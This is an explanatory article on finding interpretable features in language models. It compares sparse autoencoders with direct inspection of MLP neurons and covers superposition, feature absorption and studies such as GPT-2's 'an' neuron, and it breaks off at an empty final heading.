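# Finding interpretable features in language models: sparse autoencoders and direct inspection of neurons

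## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out the numbers at any stage, but they come without an explanation of what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

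Researchers hope to recover features, which are properties of the text that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a word being a surname. Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. They can look for features by studying the network's own units, its neurons, individually. They can also train a second, much simpler network on the model's internal numbers and study the units of that network. This second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, or SAE.

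### A token's path through a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it has the same main parts as the larger models but fewer of them.

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token includes any space before the word, so " Hello" and "Hello" are different tokens (Hugging Face, *GPT-2*). An embedding table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. The stream passes through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits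 into probabilities.

Each attention layer has 12 heads, which work side by side. A head moves information between tokens: it takes something from the residual stream of an earlier token and adds it to the stream of the current one. In "Marie Curie was born in", the vector for "Curie" at first holds nothing about "Marie", and only attention can bring that in. An MLP layer works on one token's vector at a time. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its output as

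$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where $x$ is the (normalised) residual stream vector. In GPT-2 Small, $W_{in}$ expands the 768 numbers into 3,072, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ changes each of the 3,072 separately, and $W_{out}$ projects the result back to 768.

A neuron is one of those 3,072 numbers, taken after $\sigma$ and before the projection back. Its value on a given token is its activation, $a_j = \sigma(w_{in}^j \cdot x + b_{in}^j)$. The input weights $w_{in}^j$ determine which vectors activate the neuron. The layer adds $a_j$ times the output weights $w_{out}^j$ to the residual stream, so these weights determine what the neuron contributes. The twelve layers have 36,864 neurons in all. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to just below zero, so a GPT-2 neuron's activation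 is rarely exactly zero.

The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no single coordinate is special. The neurons inside the MLP layer can't be rotated this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately. This gives some reason to hope that individual neurons mean something.

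### Inspecting a neuron directly

The procedure needs nothing beyond the model and a large body of text.

1. Run the model over the text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and collect the passages where it is highest.
2. Look for what the passages have in common and write down a guess, for example "responds to years".
3. Test the guess on text that played no part in forming it. The new text should include passages that fit the guess and passages that only nearly fit.
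4. Multiply the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, $W_U w_{out}$. The result is one number per vocabulary token, and it shows which next tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses.
5. Ablate the neuron: replace its activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and see how the model's predictions change.

People often stop after step 2, but the top passages show only where a unit is most active, and a guess that is far too broad can fit all of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "responds to the word stop" gets a high score on a common automated test, although it is wrong about most uses of the word. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests, some by observation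 and some by intervention, to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

Steps 4 and 5 examine a neuron's effects, which can't be determined by reading the inputs that activate it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which automated the first three steps, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might be part of a running count of sentences, and the activating passages would look the same either way. Step 4 is quick but approximate, because it follows only the direct path from the neuron to the output and ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution. Ablation includes the later layers, but Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seem to duplicate one another, so a small effect from removing one neuron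 is weak evidence that the model doesn't use what that neuron represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers use SAEs to try to find those directions without assuming that any of them lines up with a neuron.

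It starts from an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, taken from one fixed place in the model, and passes it through $n$ units called latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. In the version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, the two halves of the network are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{pre}$ from the input vector $x$, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. ReLU then sets the negative numbers to zero. The resulting numbers, $z$, are the latents' activations. The decoder rebuilds $x$ by multiplying each latent's column of $W_{dec}$ by its activation and adding the results. These columns are directions in the space of $x$, and they are the candidate features.

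Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays frozen:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without the penalty, a network with more latents than dimensions could rebuild every vector perfectly through latents that mean nothing. Each active latent adds to the penalty, so the solutions with the lowest loss use few of them.

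An autoencoder can also lower the penalty without making its latents any sparser. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that the usual remedy is to fix the length of each decoder column at 1.

Training SAEs takes a lot of data. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with only 512 neurons to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Large SAEs tend to waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which have stopped activating. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

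### An example by hand

Suppose the activation has two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all offsets and biases are zero.

Take $x$ = (−1, 2). The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction:

- latent 1: (1)(−1) + (0)(2) = −1
- latent 2: (−0.6)(−1) + (0.8)(2) = 2.2
- latent 3: (−0.6)(−1) + (−0.8)(2) = −1

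ReLU removes the two negative numbers, so $z$ = (0, 2.2, 0). The decoder returns 2.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.32, 1.76), which is close to $x$, with a squared error of 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16.

The same three directions allow other answers. Half a unit of latent 1 plus 2.5 units of latent 2 would rebuild $x$ exactly. Whether that is better depends on $\lambda$:

| Latent activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
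|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2.5, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| (0, 2.2, 0) | (−1.32, 1.76) | 0.16 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| (0, 1.95, 0) | (−1.17, 1.56) | 0.2225 | 1.95 | 0.4175 | 1.1975 |

The exact answer with two latents has the lower loss at $\lambda$ = 0.1, but the single latent does at 0.5. The number of features an SAE uses to represent a vector therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage, in which the penalty pulls every activation below the value that gives the most accurate copy. With latent 2 alone, that value is 2.2, but at $\lambda$ = 0.5 the loss is lower at 1.95.

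Much of the later work on SAE design tries to keep the sparsity and lose the shrinkage. The common variants differ in the nonlinearity:

- A ReLU SAE keeps every positive number and relies on the penalty in the loss to make most of them vanish.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, sets anything below $\theta$ to zero and leaves anything above it untouched, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their activations.

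For the activation (1, 1), the encoder above gives 1, 0.2 and −1.4. A ReLU SAE keeps the stray 0.2 on latent 2. Lowering that latent's bias by 0.2 would remove it, but would also reduce latent 2 from 2.2 to 2.0 on the earlier vector. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.2 and keeps the 2.2. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Both designs remain in use. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a large public collection of only JumpReLU SAEs, while *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

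### What "unsupervised" covers

Papers on SAEs call the method unsupervised, which is true of the training. Nobody labels text as French, legal or sarcastic, and the only training target is the activation vector. A probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from activations, needs labelled examples of that property from the start.

Researchers make many decisions in the rest of the process, including the choice of layer, training text, number of latents and value of $\lambda$ or $k$. Training produces a numbered list of unnamed latents, so a researcher who wants one that indicates whether the model recognises a named entity, for example, has to search for it. The latents are named later, often by another language model. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, GPT-4o-mini labelled one latent from a GPT-2 Small SAE "occurrences of the article 'a' in various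 contexts".

Such a label is a hypothesis, and it can be checked with almost the same steps used to inspect a neuron, with the decoder column in place of the output weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a model describe each latent and then use the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. Predictions from one description, "actions performed by a subject or object", had a correlation of −0.11 with the real activations, so it was useless as a label. They also ablated a latent that responds to apostrophes, and the next-token score that fell most was that of "s", as one would expect.

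Neurons don't require labels either. Gurnee and colleagues picked out promising ones without labels by looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. So being unsupervised distinguishes SAEs from probes much more than from neurons.

### Where the SAE is attached

A researcher can train an SAE on any vector inside the model, and the choice decides what a comparison with neurons can mean.

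Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the MLP layer's hidden activations, which are the neurons themselves. Each latent's direction is then a weighted combination of neurons, and one can check directly whether a latent is just a single neuron. This gives the cleanest comparison between latents and neurons. An SAE on the MLP layer's output is instead trained on the vector after it has been projected back to the residual stream's width, which in GPT-2 Small is 768 numbers instead of 3,072. Its latents still describe what one layer's neurons compute, but each latent may involve a great many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE latents tend to be dense combinations of neurons.

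Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 Small SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8. The stream at that point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers, so a latent may reflect something that no single layer's neurons compute. If a latent looks clearer than the neurons of layer 8, part of the difference may come from where the SAE was trained rather than from the method. Some papers also compare such latents with the stream's raw coordinates, which are a weak baseline because they have no special status. The terminology can be confusing too. The Neuronpedia page for the "a" latent has a list headed "Neuron Alignment", but its entries are coordinates of the residual stream, because that is where the SAE was trained. The top entry accounts for 1.4% of the latent's direction.

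Public collections now include SAEs for several sites in a model. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* lists SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with transcoders, a related tool.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. In Dunefsky and colleagues' notation, the loss is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the prediction. A transcoder therefore approximates the computation that the layer's neurons carry out, whereas an SAE breaks down a vector that the model has already computed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version that predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

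## Why features may not line up with neurons

Superposition is the main reason to expect that a language model doesn't use one neuron for each feature, and most of the case for SAEs depends on it. If each feature had its own neuron, a researcher could list the features by inspecting each neuron, and an SAE would add nothing.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew the true features in advance. Each network receives a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it into a shorter vector $h$, and tries to rebuild the list:

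$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Unless two directions are perpendicular, activating one feature also changes the reading for the other. This effect is called interference, and its size is the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$.

Take three equally important features and only two dimensions. When the features are rare enough, the best way to fit in all three is to point them 120 degrees apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle: $W_1$ = (1, 0), $W_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $W_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so

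$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1 and $b$ is zero. If only feature 1 is active, the readings before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU sets both negative numbers to zero, so the network rebuilds the list perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1). The ReLU turns these into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives a squared error of 0.5. If all three are active, their directions cancel, the network outputs zeros, and the squared error is 3.

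The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. The network then always gets the first two right, and the best it can do for the third is to output its average value. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected errors are:

| $p$ | Triangle: $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ | Third feature dropped: $p - p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
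| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

Sharing causes error only when two features are active at once, so for rare features this error shrinks with $p^2$, while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only with $p$. At $p = 0.01$, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller than the error from dropping the third feature. When $p$ is above one in three, dropping the third feature is better.

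The triangle depends on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature would produce readings of −0.5 on the other two, and for rare features the triangle's loss would be about $1.5p$, which is more than the loss from dropping one feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

Their trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Each network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the more frequent features within a single network also tended to be better represented. Most features had a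 direction of length near either 1 or 0, so a network that uses superposition may still leave some features out.

A language model's layers have far more than two dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each neuron in a GPT-2 Small layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. Many features of text are also very rare. Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names appear less than once in a million tokens, yet language models have learned some of them.

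The toy networks also tended to let features interfere when they rarely occurred together. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that one neuron in their one-layer transformer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But this evidence is indirect, because one can't observe and count the true features of a language model. The toy results show that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

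### Why some neurons should match features anyway

One could freely rotate the triangle or the residual stream, but not the neurons of an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity makes their axes special. Such axes are called a privileged basis.

A two-neuron example shows why features might line up with neurons. Suppose each of two features has its own neuron, followed by a ReLU. When only feature 2 is active, the neurons receive (0, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the features are instead rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons receive $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Feature 2 alone now gives (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Rotating back gives 0.5 for both features, so feature 1 appears active even though only feature 2 was.

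A network can avoid this by adding large positive biases, which keep the neurons' inputs positive, where the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen in networks trained only to copy their input. They therefore trained others to compute absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them. Without sharing, the 40 neurons in these networks could handle only 20 of the 100 features.

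When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, some neurons began to represent several. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have neurons of their own. Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for the others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the main feature, and the other features would appear only among the weaker activations, so a researcher who read only the passages that activated it most strongly would call it monosemantic.

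Superposition pushes features away from the neuron axes, but the nonlinearity pulls them back, and only measurements can show which effect is stronger in a given model. Some recent measurements favour neurons more than the early SAE papers did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

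If superposition were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, training models without superposition might remove them. Bricken and colleagues tried this before they turned to SAEs by encouraging sparse activations during training, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The explanation uses a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, all are equally likely, and each determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

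If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the correct token with probability 1 when A is present, which is a quarter of the time, and its loss is zero. The rest of the time it spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens remain equally likely whether the neuron is on or off, so the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favours the neuron that mixes two features.

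The reason is that an on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. The best choice can change if the features' frequencies differ. If A made up half of the data and the other three features shared the rest equally, firing on A alone would give a loss of about 0.55, compared with about 0.61 for firing on A and B. The example shows that a polysemantic neuron can be the better solution, but not that it always is.

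It also shows a limit of SAEs. In superposition, two features have different directions, so a good enough method might separate them. Here the neuron takes the same value for A as for B, so the layer has already lost the difference and no SAE trained on that neuron could recover it.

### Models trained to have cleaner neurons

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture could not make it fully monosemantic. Later researchers have come closer to a fully monosemantic model than that conclusion might suggest.

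Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead of relying mainly on sparse activations. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

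One of the tasks Gao and colleagues studied was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the model they examined, one neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head ten layers later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. For each of 20 such tasks, they extracted a circuit, the small set of units and connections that accounts for the behaviour. Across the tasks, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with the same training loss.

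Circuit size is only indirect evidence about neurons, and the method used to extract a circuit can give misleading results. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication on short English stories that mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 units that solved a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy, with over 95% accuracy. Some units had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full model. These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't show whether weight-sparse training makes neurons cleaner.

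In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This is better evidence that sparse training helps, although most weights still had no short rule that passed the test.

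The original conclusion still holds in its strict form. Gao and colleagues checked some of their units on the full training distribution and found that some but not all were monosemantic. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. A little activation sparsity helped but too much hurt, which agrees with the earlier failures.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a more direct challenge. It describes a language model whose MLP layers keep only their largest activations. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, and moderately wider layers could make up for the drop in performance. Width may explain part of the difference from the earlier attempts. If the one-neuron model had four neurons, one for each feature, its loss would be zero, and mixing features could not lower it further. However, a high automated score does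 not prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

None of this gives researchers neurons that are easy to interpret in the models people use. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. For an existing model, researchers can either read its neurons as they are or look for other directions in its activation space.

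### When sparse coding can find hidden directions

Features in superposition can sometimes be recovered if they are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once, even though the activation vector has fewer entries than there are features.

In the triangle, suppose feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value 0.4, and feature 3 is inactive. The vector $h$ is then (0.8, 0.35). The network's readings of the three features are (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so the ReLU sets feature 2 to 0 even though it is active. But someone who knows the three directions can recover the original values exactly by searching for the non-negative combination that rebuilds $h$ with the smallest total activation. This works because every other solution adds the same extra amount to all three features. The search fails when all three features are active. For example, the values (1, 1, 1) give $h$ = (0, 0), the same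 vector as when no feature is active.

Recovery therefore depends on few features being active at once. Bricken and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also worry that a very powerful search could find features that the language model cannot read, as happened with feature 2 above. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, which they regard as an advantage.

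An SAE also has to learn the feature directions. If features are rare and mostly occur separately, many activation vectors will point almost exactly along a single feature's direction, so the SAE can learn the directions from the data. But if two features always occur together in the same proportion, only their sum appears in the activations, and no method that uses activations alone can separate them.

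In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested a case that should be easy. They created four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that feature 1 could occur only when feature 0 was also present, the SAE no longer learned the two features separately.

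### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty causes this because it rewards a small total activation whether or not the latents match the true features. Many features of language form hierarchies like the one in this experiment. For example, whenever the word "short" appears, the feature "starts with S" should be present too.

Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions $f_S$ and $f_{short}$, each of length 1. With one latent per feature, the word "short" activates both latents at 1, so the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 2. The SAE can reduce the penalty to 1.41 by pointing the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions, because that latent can then reconstruct the vector perfectly by itself with an activation of 1.41. The encoder must also keep the "starts with S" latent at zero on this word, which it does by subtracting the "short" direction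 from that latent's input weights.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they prove that it pays at every intermediate stage. Their proof lets the second latent's decoder column grow longer as it absorbs more. If one fixes the column's length at 1, as is usual, and lets $\delta$ run from no absorption (0) to full absorption (1), the total activation on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

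which also falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. The hierarchy needn't be perfect either. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs that contained both, from 1 on inputs with the general feature alone.

Feature splitting is a milder effect of the same kind, in which several specific latents replace one general latent. It tends to happen as SAEs get larger or sparser. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the specific latents, and having them separate may even be useful. With absorption, the general latent is still there and seems to cover every case, but it misses some.

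First letters are a good test because the right answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, and trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream at that word. They picked the SAE latent that best matched each probe, and scored the probes and latents with F1, which combines precision (how many of the detections are correct) and recall (how many of the true cases the detector finds). No SAE scored as well as the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many active latents tended to have low precision and high recall.

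Latent 6510 in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

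Ablation confirmed that the model used the information about S in latent 1085, the latent for "short". Removing this latent had a far larger effect on the first-letter answer than removing any other. The large effect disappeared when the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085 before repeating the ablation.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. TopK SAEs have no penalty on total activation, but they showed absorption too, because using one latent for two features leaves room for another among the $k$ active latents. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The measure probably underestimates how common it is, because it counts a case only when the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

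Absorption is hard to notice by ordinary inspection, because latent 6510's top passages would all contain words that start with S. Only a test on words chosen in advance shows which ones the latent misses. Neurons can have gaps too, but those are part of the language model itself, whereas a latent's gaps may come from the SAE's training. A latent for whether the model recognises a named entity would run the same risk, because recognition is a general property and the SAE may also have latents for particular famous names.

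## What direct inspection of neurons has found

Inspecting neurons directly avoids the side effects of SAE training, but it only helps if the neurons are interpretable. Most studies that tested this on transformers date from 2020 to 2024. They found some neurons with an obvious function and many more that nobody has explained.

### A neuron that predicts "an"

GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it has to output " a" or " an" before the noun that determines which is correct. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, looked for the part of the model that selects the article.

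They first needed a prompt for which " an" was clearly the top prediction. They couldn't find one for GPT-2 Small, so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers with 5,120 neurons each. Their prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%.

Next they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. The score for " an" jumped relative to " a" after the MLP layer in block 31.

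To test whether that layer caused the prediction, they used activation patching. Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes the model predict " a". They ran the lemon prompt again and again, each time copying in one piece of the model's activations from the apple prompt. If $D$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the score for each patch is

$$\frac{D_{patched} - D_{lemon}}{D_{apple} - D_{lemon}}$$

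A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for " an". If $D$ were 2 on the apple prompt, −2 on the lemon prompt and 0 after the patch, the score would be 0.5. Patching the whole of MLP layer 31 scored 0.49. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer scored 0.50, so the other 5,119 neurons together added nothing.

To check whether the neuron mattered beyond a single prompt, Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. The more active neuron 892 was, the more often the model's top prediction was " an", and at the highest activations it was always " an". This happens because the neuron directly raises the score of " an". Its output weights have a far larger dot product with the vector for " an" than any other neuron's do.

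This result is clear but covers only the last step. Earlier layers must predict that a word like "apple" is coming, and Miller and Neo found no single layer that stood out when they looked at what activates the neuron.

They also looked for similar neurons for other tokens. A neuron in layer 28 seemed to match " though" well, but its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model predicted that word, because the neuron also promotes " however". The search worked better when they required that no other neuron promote the token as much and that the neuron promote no other token as much. For the five best pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked the prediction.

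Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied which attention heads activate neurons of this kind. In GPT-2 Large, one head activates a neuron for "number" in phrases like "debuted at number one", and another activates it in phrases like "passport number". Because several contexts trigger the neuron, a researcher who looked only at its inputs might call it polysemantic, even though it has a single effect. These examples are clearer than most. When GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the heads and used them to predict which heads would be active on new prompts, the average score was about 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

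### MLP layers as key-value memories

The "an" neuron fits an earlier general account of MLP layers, proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In that account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value that promotes the tokens likely to come next.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and computed each one's activation on every beginning of every sentence in the training data. For "I love dogs", the beginnings are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in natural language processing then read the 25 beginnings that activated each neuron most. They noted every pattern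 that occurred in at least three of the 25 and marked it as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, where one neuron responded to text about television shows.

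The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token each neuron promotes most was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but most neurons still failed this test. A layer's output also usually combines the contributions of many neurons. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

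The annotation results are also weaker evidence that neurons are interpretable than they first appear. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so finding a pattern didn't mean that the neuron had one meaning. The threshold for counting a pattern was also lenient, at three examples out of 25, and the study had no comparison with random sentences or random directions.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, made that comparison on BERT, an older Google language model. They collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units, and did the same for 33 random directions. Two annotators judged these sets, mixed with sets of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in:

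- 80% of the sets for single units
- 82% of the sets for random directions
- 14% of the sets of random sentences

The patterns also changed with the source of the text. On questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these patterns by noting that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will be close together and have something in common.

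The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final layer, not MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to show clearer patterns than random directions. The result casts doubt on the method of interpreting units from their top examples more than on the interpretability of neurons. A pattern shared by a unit's top examples is weak evidence of what the unit represents unless the pattern also appears with other kinds of text and is clearer than those found for random directions.

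### Tests on every neuron in a model

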